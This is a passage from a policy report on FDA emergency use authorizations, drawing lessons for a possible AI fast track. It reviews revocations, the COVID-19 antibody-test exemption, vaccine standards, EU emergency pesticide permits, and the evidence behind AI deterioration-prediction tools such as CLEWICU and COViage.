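The power was also controversial from the start. *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021) recounts a dispute over the US military's compulsory anthrax vaccinations. The FDA had approved the vaccine for anthrax caught through the skin, but the Defense Department was worried about airborne anthrax. Six service members sued in 2003, and a court stopped the programme because the department had neither obtained their consent nor asked the president to waive it. The first EUA, in 2005, covered airborne anthrax and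 allowed vaccinations to resume.

The FDA then used the power sparingly until 2020. It issued 22 EUAs during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, compared with more than 400 in the first thirteen months of COVID-19.

Developers of emergency products can also be protected from lawsuits. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the health secretary issue a separate declaration that shields those who make, distribute or administer a covered product. Lawsuits are then allowed only for death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct", which is extremely hard to prove. A government fund offers compensation instead, but people must apply within a year of receiving the product. Parasidis and colleagues cite a report that the fund had paid only 10% of claims. The fund turned down one man who had a baseball-sized growth on his arm after a swine flu vaccination, because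 he had filed shortly after the deadline.

Legal protection may persuade a company to supply a product it would otherwise consider too risky. But it removes one of the company's reasons to hold back a product it has doubts about, and leaves patients to bear more of the losses from a mistake. If an AI fast track offered similar protection, it would need stricter checks on what developers submit and a fund that reliably pays people who are harmed.

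### Learning from real use

Sherkow, a law professor, sees the EUA as a way for regulators to learn. He compares it to a regulatory sandbox, which the UK's financial regulator proposed in 2015. In a sandbox, companies try new products on real customers under lighter rules and report the results to the regulator. EUAs are similarly limited in scope and time, developers help shape their terms, and the FDA can change those terms as it learns more. Ordinary approval puts most data collection before the decision, while an EUA leaves some of it until afterwards.

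Diagnostic tests are his best example. By mid-June 2021 the FDA had issued 350 emergency use authorizations (EUAs) for them, compared with 10 for treatments, and tests were becoming cheaper and more accurate. The University of Illinois validated its own saliva test against one that already had an EUA, and for much of the pandemic it tested over 10,000 people a day.

Tests suit this approach because a laboratory can quickly check a result against a better test. With a drug, researchers can learn little from a patient's recovery unless they can compare it with what happened to similar patients who didn't get the drug. The hospital's model falls in between. Staff would know within days whether a patient got worse, but an alarm that led nurses to prevent the deterioration would look like a false alarm.

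Sherkow also argues that products with an EUA should turn out to be unsafe or ineffective more often than approved ones. If they didn't, ordinary approval would be too cautious. So a revocation doesn't prove that the FDA was wrong to authorize the product, given what it knew at the time. But this defence works only if someone discovers the failures before they do much harm.

Sherkow describes continual data reporting as part of the bargain for emergency authorization, but the statutory clause he cites makes collecting data on safety and effectiveness optional. He also acknowledges that authorized COVID-19 treatments hampered recruitment for trials of other drugs, a problem London and Kimmelman had warned about. If learning is the justification for early release, a fast track should require it. Authorization for a hospital's AI model could require a comparison between wards, set a date for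 the results, and lapse if the developer doesn't deliver them.

### Discretion and political pressure

Parasidis and colleagues are more worried about how officials reach the decision. Emergencies create intense pressure to release products, and the EUA standard leaves the FDA more discretion than ordinary approval does. Almost any promising product meets the standard of "may be effective", so officials under pressure from a president or a company can rarely reply that the law forbids authorization.

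In March 2020, after a small non-randomized study of hydroxychloroquine, President Trump called the drug a "game changer". The FDA authorized it nine days later and revoked the authorization in June. The timing doesn't prove that political pressure caused the authorization, and Parasidis and colleagues say only that agency leaders sometimes gave in, or appeared to give in, to pressure.

The White House also pushed for the Pfizer vaccine, reportedly telling the FDA's commissioner on 11 December 2020 to authorize it by the end of the day or resign. The FDA authorized it that day, though it denied that pressure had affected its review. But the vaccine had been through a large randomized trial, and a panel of outside advisers had voted 17 to 4 in favour the day before. The FDA had also committed to a stricter standard for COVID-19 vaccines because healthy people would receive them. If the pressure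 had any effect, it probably only made the authorization come sooner.

Even the appearance of interference can do harm. In a poll that Sherkow cites, the share of Americans who said they would get a vaccine as soon as one was available fell from 69% in mid-August 2020 to 58% in October. The FDA had not yet authorized any vaccine, so problems with an authorized vaccine could not have caused the drop. A lower standard may therefore bring a product to market sooner but leave fewer people willing to use it. Similarly, clinicians who distrust an AI tool could ignore its correct alarms.

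Sherkow also warns that a lower standard could spread to ordinary approvals. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, even though the agency's advisers had overwhelmingly voted against it. Two FDA lawyers in private practice suggested that reviewers had grown used to the emergency standard. This is only one case, and Sherkow accepts that its causes were probably complex.

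Parasidis and colleagues recommend more demanding studies before authorization, better assessment afterwards and public explanations that include what the FDA doesn't know. A higher minimum would sometimes delay a product that works, but the vaccines show that developers can meet a demanding standard quickly if they know about it early. For AI tools, regulators could set minimum evidence for each type of system before an emergency begins, when no particular company or politician is waiting for an answer.

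Elected officials should have some role in emergency authorization, because science alone can't determine how much risk the public should accept. They can reasonably decide that an emergency justifies accepting more risk, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a particular product works. Section 564 gives both decisions to the health secretary, who chooses to rely on the FDA for the second and could overrule it. It also commits these decisions to agency discretion, which leaves courts little room to review them. An AI fast track could instead let ministers declare the emergency and give an independent body the final decision on whether a system meets the standard.

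## Why were pandemic authorizations revoked, and how did the rest end?

Before COVID-19, the FDA had few emergency use authorizations (EUAs) to end. It issued about 60 between 2008 and 2020, according to Nicolaus (2021) in *EUA to Approved Pipeline for COVID-19 Tests*. The COVID-19 authorizations, some of which covered whole categories of products, put more than 800 products into use. The FDA could revoke these authorizations one at a time, or the health secretary could end many at once by terminating the EUA declaration they were based on.

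The official ground for a revocation is a poor guide to its cause. In April 2025 the FDA revoked the authorizations of four COVID-19 tests because their owners were not making, using or distributing them. FDA's *Revocation of Four Authorizations of Emergency Use of In Vitro Diagnostic Devices* (2025) gives the ground for all four as protecting "the public health or safety". The FDA gave the same ground when it revoked the authorization of a Cue Health test that had become unreliable. A count of revocations by legal ground would therefore mix risky products with ones that nobody sold any more. Asking who requested the revocation doesn't help much either, because the holder of the authorization did so in four of these five cases:

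| Product | Authorized | Revoked | Did the holder ask? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 28 March 2020 | 15 June 2020 | Yes | A large trial found no benefit |
| Chembio antibody test | 14 April 2020 | 16 June 2020 | No | Too many false results |
| Bamlanivimab, used alone | 9 November 2020 | 16 April 2021 | Yes | New variants resisted it |
| Cue Health's first COVID-19 test | 10 June 2020 | 9 October 2024 | Yes | The company changed it without permission |
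| Lucira All-In-One test | 17 November 2020 | 2 April 2025 | Yes | Its new owner did not distribute it |

### A drug that did not work

The hydroxychloroquine authorization let doctors give the drug, from a government stockpile, to patients hospitalized with COVID-19 who could not take part in a clinical trial. In principle, that limit protected recruitment for trials, which London and Kimmelman worried about. But it also meant that doctors would learn little from treating these patients about whether the drug worked.

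The clearest answer came from Britain's RECOVERY trial. Its researchers randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several treatments, so one comparison group served several drugs. Patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting, which can bias subjective measures such as how ill a patient feels. But the main outcome was death within 28 days, which leaves much less room for bias.

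Peter Horby, Martin Landray and their colleagues published the hydroxychloroquine result in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. Of 1,561 patients who received the drug, 27.0% died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 who received usual care. That difference could be due to chance, since the data were compatible with anything from a death rate 3% lower on the drug to one 23% higher. This range rules out a large benefit but not a modest harm. Patients on the drug were also less likely to leave hospital alive within 28 days (59.6% compared with 62.9%).

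Doctors could not have learned this from their own patients. Three-quarters of the people on usual care survived, so a doctor who gave hydroxychloroquine to 20 patients and saw 15 survive would have seen about the same result without it.

The trial enrolled patients in this comparison from 25 March to 5 June 2020, so the answer took about ten weeks. The US authorization began three days after enrollment started and ended ten days after enrollment closed. When the FDA revoked the authorization, it cited the trial's result and also concluded that the recommended doses were unlikely to act against the virus.

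Sherkow's point that a revocation doesn't prove the original decision wrong applies only partly here. The FDA couldn't have known how the trial would turn out, but it knew that the evidence was weak and that hospitals had plenty of patients to randomize, so it could have limited the drug to trials. The Regulatory Review's *Emergency Use or Overuse?* summarizes a similar criticism by Kyle Thomson, a former counsel at the American Medical Association, and Herschel Nachlis of Dartmouth College. They argue that the episode exposed the FDA to weak evidence and to pressure from groups without health expertise, and they recommend using advisory committees and explaining decisions more clearly to the public.

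### Treatments that new variants defeated

Bamlanivimab was a laboratory-made antibody that attached to the virus's spike protein and kept it from entering cells. Unlike hydroxychloroquine, it had some support from a randomized trial when the FDA authorized it. But some viruses had mutations in the part of the spike that the antibody recognized, and the share of sequenced US viruses likely to resist it rose from about 5% in mid-January 2021 to about 20% in late March. The antibody's maker, Eli Lilly, asked the FDA to revoke the authorization for using it alone, and the FDA did so in April. Doctors could still give it with a second antibody.

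The FDA relied on laboratory tests of whether the antibody could still block each variant and on genetic surveillance of how common each variant was, rather than waiting for a trial to show that patients were doing worse. Neither kind of evidence measured patients' health directly, but both could signal a failure before it appeared in the death figures.

In January 2022, after the Omicron variant took over, the FDA restricted two antibody combinations to patients likely to have a variant that the treatment could still block. Omicron accounted for more than 99% of US cases at the time, so the restriction effectively stopped their use. But the authorizations remained in place, and doctors could have resumed treatment if a susceptible variant had returned. By the end of January 2023, the FDA had stopped the use of every authorized antibody that targeted the virus itself.

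An AI tool can fail in the same way even if nobody changes it. Vaccination, a new variant or a new treatment might change which patients arrive at the hospital and how their illness develops. A model that predicted which patients would deteriorate in the first wave could start to miss such patients in the third. The hospital can't tell from a good result before release when that will happen. It would need something like the FDA's variant surveillance, such as regularly checking the model's predictions for its most recent patients, and would have to decide beforehand how poor a result should lead it to restrict the model.

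### A company that changed its test

Cue Health sold a small device that detected the virus's genetic material in a nasal swab. The FDA authorized it for clinics and similar settings in June 2020 and for home use in March 2021. An emergency authorization covers a specific version of a product. The FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026) tells companies to contact the agency before changing a product, because some changes need its agreement and others need a new authorization.

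FDA inspectors found that Cue had changed its tests without permission, and the FDA said the changes made the tests less reliable at detecting the virus. In May 2024 the agency sent the company a warning letter and told the public not to use the tests. *FDA revokes EUA for Cue Health's Covid-19 tests* (Deswal, 2024) reports that Cue was worth about $2.3 billion when it went public in 2021, but had laid off all its staff by 24 May 2024 and filed for bankruptcy four days later. The FDA put the recall of the tests in its middle class, for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm.

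The FDA revoked the authorization in October, five months after the warning, by which time the company had no employees. Only the warning could have protected someone who had a Cue test at home. In terms of the earlier rule, *D* ended when users heard that the product was unreliable and stopped relying on it, not when the FDA withdrew its legal permission. A fast track for AI would therefore need a way to reach users, or to switch a system off, that still worked if the developer went out of business.

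Cue had also obtained full authorization for a COVID-19 test, which the FDA dates to November 2023. Meeting the ordinary standard for one product evidently did not ensure that the company followed the rules for its emergency products. Unapproved changes are a greater worry for AI because a developer can alter software overnight when it is already in use at thousands of hospitals. If an authorization doesn't specify the version it covers, the evidence behind it may soon apply only to a version that is no longer in use.

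### Companies that no longer wanted permission

Most withdrawals were more routine. Four tests lost their authorizations in April 2025. Two were Lucira home tests whose authorizations had passed to Pfizer, which told the FDA that it did not distribute them. The third belonged to MAWD Laboratories, which had received its authorization in October 2023, five months after the public health emergency expired, and had since stopped using the test. The fourth belonged to Nuclein, which stopped making it on 1 January 2025, twelve days after the FDA gave full authorization to a Nuclein test that detected both COVID-19 and flu.

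None of this is evidence that the FDA set its standard too low. Nuclein's case may even be a success, since a product that met the ordinary standard was available when the one with emergency authorization left the market. We therefore can't conclude much from a high number of revocations until somebody sorts them by cause.

Recording the cause of a revocation as "company request" can also hide a safety problem. Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen asked the FDA to revoke the authorization of its COVID-19 vaccine in May 2023, after the last US doses had expired, and the agency did so in June. But the FDA had restricted the vaccine a year earlier because it caused rare and sometimes fatal blood clots, which was why so few people still wanted it.

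### The antibody tests that needed no authorization

At first, the FDA did not hold antibody tests even to the emergency standard. These tests detect signs of past infection in the blood. They are poor at diagnosing a current infection, because antibodies take days or weeks to appear. In early 2020 officials wanted the tests mainly to learn how far the virus had spread, and the FDA judged that they carried less risk than diagnostic tests.

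On 16 March 2020 the FDA announced that companies could sell antibody tests without an EUA. The agency did not look at the data before a test went on sale. A company had to check its own test, notify the FDA, state on the label that the agency had not reviewed the test, and warn that the result should not be the only basis for diagnosing an infection.

Well over a hundred tests reached the market within weeks. Some were inaccurate, and some companies promoted their tests for diagnosis at home or falsely claimed that the FDA had approved them. Buyers could not easily tell good tests from bad ones, so the bad tests also damaged confidence in the good ones.

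The FDA reversed the policy on 4 May. Companies now had to apply for an EUA within ten business days of notifying the agency, or of the new policy if their test was already on sale. The FDA also published guidance that a test should correctly identify at least 90% of people who had antibodies and at least 95% of those who did not.

Even a test that met these minimums could mislead people. Suppose 5% of a town has had the virus and 1,000 residents take the test. It would correctly identify 45 of the 50 who have had the virus and wrongly report antibodies in about 48 of the other 950, so its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, would be about 49%. If the test correctly cleared only 85% of uninfected people, it would produce about 143 false positives, and its positive predictive value would fall to 24%. People with false positives would wrongly believe they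 had already had COVID-19, and some might take more risks as a result.

Such errors are also hard to notice. A patient whom the hospital's model wrongly rates as safe may get visibly worse, but someone with a false positive antibody result feels well and has no reason to doubt it. User complaints were therefore unlikely to expose a bad test, which made checking tests before sale more important.

Anand Shah and Jeffrey Shuren, two senior FDA officials, explained the reversal on the day it took effect. They described the March policy as a reasonable attempt to give the country early access to tests, and said the agency had never meant its flexibility to permit fraud. They also described a programme in which the National Cancer Institute independently checked antibody tests. The Chembio test in the table, which did have an EUA, lost it in June after further evaluation showed it gave too many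 false results.

By February 2021 Shuren had become more critical. He and Timothy Stenzel, who ran the FDA office responsible for these tests, acknowledged in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the March policy had been flawed and that the agency should not have let the tests onto the market without authorizing them. Their admission carries some weight because regulators rarely criticize their own decisions so openly, but an agency also has an interest in finding its reviews necessary.

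The FDA based the exemption on the risk of antibody tests when used as labeled, which probably was lower than that of diagnostic tests. But once the tests were on open sale, the agency had little control over how people used them. An exemption for "low-risk" AI tools would also assume that people will use them as intended. A system that hospitals buy to schedule beds might seem to need little testing, but a crowded ward might start using its output to decide which patients can go home.

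The exemption also removed the incentive to produce good evidence. A company that spent three extra weeks validating its test would reach the market after its competitors, and its label would carry the same disclaimer as theirs. The May policy restored that incentive by requiring every test to meet the same published figures.

### The vaccines and the standard set in advance

The FDA took almost the opposite approach with vaccines. In June 2020, before any large US trial of a COVID-19 vaccine had begun, it published a minimum standard for effectiveness: a vaccine had to reduce cases of COVID-19 by at least 50% in a placebo-controlled trial, and the lower end of the statistical range around that estimate had to be above 30%. The second requirement guarded against chance results, because a small trial could easily produce an estimate of 50% for a vaccine that barely worked, but the range would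 then extend close to zero or below.

In October the FDA added a minimum for safety data: at least half the participants had to have been observed for two months or more after their last dose. The agency reasoned that serious side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks. The requirement made authorization before the November presidential election very unlikely, and the White House reportedly resisted it. The FDA published it anyway in papers for its outside advisers.

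Pfizer's vaccine easily exceeded the effectiveness minimum. Its trial had 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, for an effectiveness of 95%. Moderna's vaccine was about 94% effective and received authorization a week after Pfizer's.

The two-month rule delayed Pfizer's application by 11 days at most. The company announced its first effectiveness results on 9 November and applied for authorization on 20 November, once it had the safety data. The delay was probably shorter than that, because Pfizer also had to finish its manufacturing documents. Those days mattered in a month when well over a thousand Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day. But the first doses were scarce, and an undetected side effect could have done enormous harm because hundreds of millions of healthy people were going to receive the vaccine.

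Publishing the minimums early had two advantages over keeping a strict standard private. Companies could design their trials to meet the minimums from the start, so the requirements added little delay at the end. Publication also made political pressure easier to withstand, because when the White House pushed for authorization in December, anyone could compare the trial's results with a standard the FDA had set months before. That comparison wasn't possible for hydroxychloroquine, because the FDA had never said how much evidence it would want.

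This approach requires a clear outcome to measure. Everyone agreed that a vaccine should prevent COVID-19, and laboratories could count the cases. A health authority could set a similar minimum for the hospital's deterioration model, such as catching more patients than the nurses' points score at the same number of alarms, with a lower limit that rules out a lucky result. Regulators would find it much harder to set a minimum for a frontier model, where the main concern is a rare catastrophe that no trial could count.

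### How the emergency ended

According to FDA's *FAQs*, a public health emergency declaration expires after 90 days unless the health secretary extends it. Successive secretaries extended the COVID-19 declaration until 11 May 2023, but the four separate EUA declarations stayed in force after that date.

The government had prepared for this. The declarations originally rested on a February 2020 finding that a public health emergency existed. In March 2023, two months before the public health emergency expired, the secretary widened the finding to cover "a significant potential for" an emergency. That condition is much easier to meet, since almost any virus that has caused a pandemic could cause another serious wave.

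Some older authorizations have lasted more than a decade. In July 2026 the FDA still listed as current several tests it had authorized in 2013 for H7N9 bird flu and for MERS, a disease related to COVID-19, and others from the 2014 Ebola outbreak. In 2024 the secretary broadened the bird flu finding to cover any influenza A virus with pandemic potential. It is sensible to keep a test ready for a disease that may return, but after this long it is hard to argue that there has been no time to evaluate it properly.

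Daniel Rhoads, a microbiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told CAP Today that he would not be surprised if the FDA ended the COVID-19 test authorizations because enough fully authorized tests were available, or if it let the remaining ones continue because they were doing no harm.

The vaccine authorizations ended first. RAPS (2025), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA revoked the authorizations of the Moderna, Pfizer and Novavax vaccines on 27 August 2025, as it approved updated versions for people at higher risk. Pfizer's emergency authorization had covered children from the age of six months, but its new approval began at five years. Ending an emergency authorization can therefore take a product away from some people even when nobody has found that it doesn't work for them.

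On 29 June 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., determined that the circumstances no longer justified the remaining declarations. As of early December 2026, the three that cover tests, respirators and other medical devices are still due to end on 26 December 2026. By then some devices will have been on sale under emergency rules for more than six years, over half of that time after the public health emergency expired. FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* gives 29 June 2027 as the end date for drugs and biological products.

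Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) reports that the department decided to end the authorizations mainly because approved COVID-19 treatments were now broadly available. The department also argued that people relied less on products with only emergency authorization and that manufacturers had had years to prepare, according to MyChesCo's *HHS Sets Timetable to End COVID Emergency Authorizations*. Kennedy said that ending the declarations would reassure the public that "emergency authorities are temporary and targeted". All of these reasons would have applied to some degree well before 2026, but no rule required anyone to act on them sooner.

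### The rules for leaving

Ending the authorizations suddenly could leave hospitals without supplies, or clinics with equipment they can no longer buy parts for. FDA therefore promised 180 days' notice for devices in its *Transition Plan for Medical Devices Issued Emergency Use Authorizations* (2023), which matches the time between 29 June and 26 December 2026. During that period, companies must still meet the conditions of their authorizations.

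A company that wants to keep selling its device must apply for ordinary marketing authorization early enough for the FDA to accept the application before the deadline. Acceptance means only that the application contains everything reviewers need. If the FDA has accepted an application but not yet ruled on it, the agency does not intend to object to continued sales. Some devices may therefore remain on the market in 2027 with neither emergency nor ordinary authorization. This avoids shortages, but it also rewards companies that apply at the last moment.

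The plan treats devices differently according to how much patients depend on them. The FDA asked makers of ventilators, portable oxygen generators and similar equipment to say early whether they would seek full authorization. Those that would not had to explain what they would do about devices already in hospitals, such as restoring them to an approved version or updating their labels. An AI tool built into a hospital's routines would raise a similar problem. If nurses had stopped using their points score two years earlier, switching off the model on a fixed date could put patients at risk.

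Companies may support their applications for full authorization with data from use during the pandemic. The plan does not cover devices whose emergency authorization the FDA revoked, either because they no longer met the criteria or to protect public health, so companies cannot use the transition to keep selling them.

### Why companies waited

Relatively few test makers had sought full authorization early, mostly for financial reasons. Most tests would need a 510(k), the FDA's route for devices that resemble one already on sale. Mark Fasciano, the head of a company developing a COVID-19 test, told Nicolaus that a 510(k) required larger clinical studies than an EUA did, and that these studies were often the most expensive part of an application. Applications for home tests cost even more, because the company had to show that ordinary people could use them correctly. As Fasciano understood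 the original bargain, monitoring after release would help make up for the shorter EUA application.

Meanwhile, the market was shrinking. Milan Patel, who ran another test company, expected many firms to decide that compliance would cost more than they could earn, because so many competitors had EUAs. Luke Daum of Longhorn Vaccines & Diagnostics had faced the same choice after the 2009 swine flu pandemic. His company ran 25 repeat samples across 30 days for a single study, but gave up on full approval because it saw no continuing demand. He predicted that most small companies would again abandon their tests and that all the large ones would seek approval.

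An authorization without an end date made waiting even more attractive. While its EUA lasts, a company can sell its test with or without full authorization, so the extra studies pay off only through sales after the EUA ends. If that date is unknown and demand is falling, it is often rational for the companies best placed to produce better evidence to delay the studies, and perhaps never do them.

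One condition for an EUA is that no adequate, approved and available alternative exists, so a test's full authorization could in theory have ended its competitors' EUAs. By March 2026 the FDA's list of fully authorized COVID-19 tests had 70 entries, some of them repeat versions of the same product, yet EUAs for other tests were still in force. Only eight of the entries were dated before the public health emergency expired, although a few of the later dates belong to updated versions of tests that the FDA had authorized earlier.

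Public money helped in some cases. Ortho Clinical Diagnostics told Nicolaus in 2021 that it planned to submit applications for three of its tests by the end of that year, and that a federal agency was helping to pay for them. Two of the three, both antibody tests, received full authorization in May 2023. Ellume, an Australian company that also told Nicolaus it would seek full clearance for its home test, does not appear on the list. A government that wants confirmatory studies of an AI tool may likewise have to pay for some of them, particularly when the tool is useful mainly in emergencies and has little market at other times.

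### Europe's temporary permits for banned pesticides

A fixed expiry date can fail to prevent permissions from lasting for years, as the European Union's pesticide rules show. They allow a member state to permit an otherwise unauthorized pesticide for up to 120 days if a danger to crops "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means".

In 2018 the EU banned the outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees. Sugar beet growers had relied on seeds coated with them to control aphids, which spread a disease that can ruin the crop. Several governments issued emergency permits and, when these expired, issued new ones for the next season. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe counted 236 emergency permits for 14 banned substances between 2019 and 2022. Nearly half of the permits were for neonicotinoids.

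These figures don't necessarily show abuse, although the group treats them as evidence of it. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority examined 17 of the permits for sugar beet and found all of them justified, because growers either had no suitable alternative or risked making the pests resistant to the ones they had. Each permit could be defensible on its own even though the series amounted to a standing exception to the ban. As long as growers could expect another permit the next year, they and the seed companies had less reason to invest in alternatives.

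On 19 January 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a member state may not use an emergency permit to allow seed treatments that an EU regulation has expressly prohibited. Pesticide Action Network Europe and others had brought the case against Belgium, which had permitted the sale and sowing of seeds treated with banned neonicotinoids. The court reasoned that the pesticide law puts the protection of health and the environment ahead of crop production. Within days, the French government abandoned its plan to allow treated sugar beet seeds for another year.

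The American and European systems failed for different reasons. In the United States, no deadline forced officials to review the COVID-19 authorizations. European officials had to decide again every season, but each time the same growers were in difficulty and officials had no better evidence or alternative than the year before. An expiry date for an AI permission would accomplish more if renewal required something the first permission did not, such as the results of a confirmatory study.

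The court barred the use of emergency powers for some decisions altogether. That is easiest when lawmakers have already examined a product and banned it, as the EU had with neonicotinoids. The ruling does not help with products that nobody has evaluated yet, as is usually the case for a new drug or AI system in an emergency.

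## How well did AI tools rushed into use during COVID-19 perform?

At least four AI tools received EUAs during the pandemic. Two of them did much the same job as the hospital's deterioration model: CLEWICU, from the Israeli company CLEW Medical, authorized on 26 May 2020, and COViage, from the Californian company Dascena, authorized on 24 September 2020. FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* (2023) also lists the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, a symptom-screening tool authorized on 19 March 2021, and ELEFT, which screens for a weakly pumping heart. ELEFT is listed under the company Anumana with a date of 15 March 2023, but that is probably when the FDA reissued the letter. ELEFT began as a product of Eko Devices, and MedTech Dive reported in May 2020 that the FDA had just authorized Eko's software for assessing heart risks in COVID-19 patients.

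These were small, single-purpose models from 2020 and 2021, so their results are weak evidence of what current AI can do. They are more useful as a record of what evidence people accepted in a hurry.

### What the FDA accepted for CLEWICU

CLEWICU analyses the records of adults in intensive care, including vital signs, medications and laboratory results. It alerts staff if it predicts that a patient will need a breathing tube within eight hours, or drugs to support unstable blood circulation. The FDA (2020) relied on a test using old patient records and a check that staff could use the software correctly. According to the FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020), CLEW built the models on records from two Massachusetts hospitals between 2006 and 2017, then tested them on records from two hospitals in another health system between December 2019 and March 2020. Testing at separate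 hospitals was more than many developers did that year, but neither set of records included COVID-19 patients.

The FDA allowed intensive care staff to use CLEWICU as an aid alongside their normal monitoring and judgement. It did not limit the tool to COVID-19 patients, because it thought such a limit would be impractical for hospitals. CLEW had to report harmful events, get the FDA's agreement before changing the software, and avoid advertising it as safe or effective. Hospitals had to train their staff and give staff and patients access to fact sheets. The FDA also waived its usual manufacturing quality rules. None of the 18 conditions required anyone to find out whether patients did better with CLEWICU than without it.

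### Seventeen false alarms out of eighteen

CLEW first reported a positive predictive value of 5.5% for respiratory failure and 19% for unstable circulation. A week after the authorization, it asked to correct these figures to 4.7% and 18.5%, and the FDA (2020) granted the request on 30 June. At the corrected values, about 20 of every 21 alarms for respiratory failure were false, as were about four of every five for unstable circulation.

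The model also missed about 46 of every 100 patients who needed a breathing tube. If it raised one correct alarm for each of the other 54, it would raise about 1,090 false alarms as well.

The alarms can be useful despite this low positive predictive value, because few patients need a breathing tube in any given eight hours. If 1 in 200 do, an alarm raises a patient's chance from 0.5% to 4.7%, and the model wrongly flags only about 5.5% of the other patients. On a ward full of severe COVID-19 cases, where perhaps 1 in 20 would need a tube, the same error rates would give a positive predictive value of about 34%. This is probably the best argument for the authorization, but it assumes that the error rates would be the same for COVID-19 patients, on whom the model had never been tested.

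The FDA only had to find it reasonable to believe that CLEWICU "may be effective" and that its benefits outweighed its risks. A false alarm was a notice on a screen about a patient staff were already watching closely, while a correct one typically gave them almost four hours' warning. The *h* in the earlier rule was probably small. But false alarms still take staff time, and nurses who see 20 of them for each correct one may start to ignore every alarm. The FDA listed a lower false alarm rate among the tool's likely benefits, although a test on old records couldn't measure its effect on a working ward.

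The FDA also had to find that no adequate, approved alternative existed. In its fact sheet, the FDA acknowledged that hospitals could buy products based on early warning scores, but noted that these didn't predict specific events such as respiratory failure. The published results don't compare CLEWICU with such a score, which is the comparison a hospital would have needed most when deciding whether to install it.

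The instructions in CLEW Medical's *CLEWICU* (2020) report that the model caught 53.7% of patients needing a breathing tube when it had 80 variables, but only 25.9% when the company cut the data to 26. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that were correct, rose from 4.7% to 8.2%. Judging the model by false alarms alone would therefore have favored the version that missed about three-quarters of these patients. Overstretched nurses may record less data, so the emergency that justified the authorization could have made the tool perform worse.

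### Which claims later won ordinary clearance

CLEW had already applied for ordinary clearance when it received its emergency use authorization (EUA). According to FDA records, the agency received the application on 18 March 2020 and cleared CLEWICU on 9 January 2021. The EUA therefore put CLEWICU on the market about seven and a half months earlier than ordinary clearance would have.

The clearance covered only part of what the EUA had allowed. A copy of the FDA's summary published by Innolitics lists predicting unstable circulation and a new label for patients at low risk of deteriorating, but not predicting respiratory failure. On updated records, the circulation model caught 60.6% of cases, with a positive predictive value of 22.3%. According to the summary, this performance was acceptable because the alerts were visual, usually came hours ahead and concerned patients already under close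 monitoring.

In January 2024 the FDA (2024) cleared CLEWICU for other critical care areas, again without the respiratory claim. The circulation model's positive predictive value was 12% on one set of records and 10% on another, compared with a target of 10%. Neither summary gives a reason for omitting the respiratory claim, and CLEW may not have asked for it. But 20 out of 21 alarms from the respiratory model were false, and the EUA that covered it was still on the FDA's list in late 2023. Because device EUAs last until December 2026 unless the FDA revokes them, a company can get its stronger claim cleared and keep emergency permission for the weaker one. An AI fast track could prevent this by giving each function its own evidence requirement and end date.

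### COViage and the trial of a different version

Dascena's evidence matched its product's intended use better. The company tested COViage on the records of COVID-19 patients admitted to three hospitals between 1 March and 3 June 2020, and none of these hospitals had supplied the training data. The FDA (2020) limited the tool to hospitalized adults with a positive COVID-19 test and told clinicians not to base decisions on it alone. The conditions on reporting harm, training staff and changing the software were much like those for CLEWICU.

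COViage uses a patient's age, sex and five vital signs to predict whether the patient will need a ventilator or drugs to support circulation during the hospital stay. It makes this prediction only once, so a patient rated "not high risk" on arrival keeps that rating even after getting worse, even though the tool is meant to warn of deterioration.

The figures below for COViage come from Dascena's *COViage Instructions for Use*, and those for CLEWICU are the corrected ones.

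| Tool and prediction | Patients caught | Positive predictive value | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEWICU, breathing tube | 53.7% | 4.7% | 20 |
| CLEWICU, circulation drugs | 56.9% | 18.5% | 4.4 |
| COViage, ventilator | 72.0% | 18.6% | 4.4 |
| COViage, circulation drugs | 70.8% | 20.5% | 3.9 |

COViage appears four times as good as CLEWICU at predicting respiratory failure mostly because more of the patients in its test needed a ventilator. Dascena's percentages and margins of error for COViage are consistent with a group of 186 patients, 25 of whom needed a ventilator. COViage rated 97 patients as high risk, and 18 of them needed a ventilator, compared with 7 of the other 89. That is about 19% of the high-risk patients, compared with about 13% of the whole group. A ward with too few nurses would have received a priority list containing more than half of its patients.

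A trial called READY produced much better results. Between 24 March and 4 May 2020, it enrolled 197 COVID-19 patients at five US health systems and ran an algorithm on their live data to predict who would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The algorithm identified 90% of those patients, compared with 78% for the Modified Early Warning Score, a points system like the one the hospital's nurses use. It also raised fewer false alarms. The trial took six weeks at the height of the first wave, which shows that a fair comparison was possible during the emergency.

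The Reagan-Udall Foundation's registry entry names COViage as the device in this trial, but the FDA seems to have authorized a different version. The trial's algorithm also used creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, and predicted 24 hours ahead. The authorized version used no blood results and made one prediction for the whole stay. The two can be compared by their diagnostic odds ratios, the odds of a flag for patients who go on to need a ventilator divided by the odds for those who don't. A useless test scores 1. The trial's algorithm scored 12.6, while the figures in Dascena's instructions give about 2.7 for the authorized version. The two evaluations used different patients and time limits, so the comparison is inexact, but a hospital that bought COViage because of the trial could have found that it performed much worse than expected.

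### Tools that hospitals adopted without waiting

Some hospitals turned to software they already had. Epic, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, had developed its Deterioration Index before the pandemic. In spring 2020, dozens of hospitals began using the index for COVID-19 patients, although no one had yet published a test of it on such patients.

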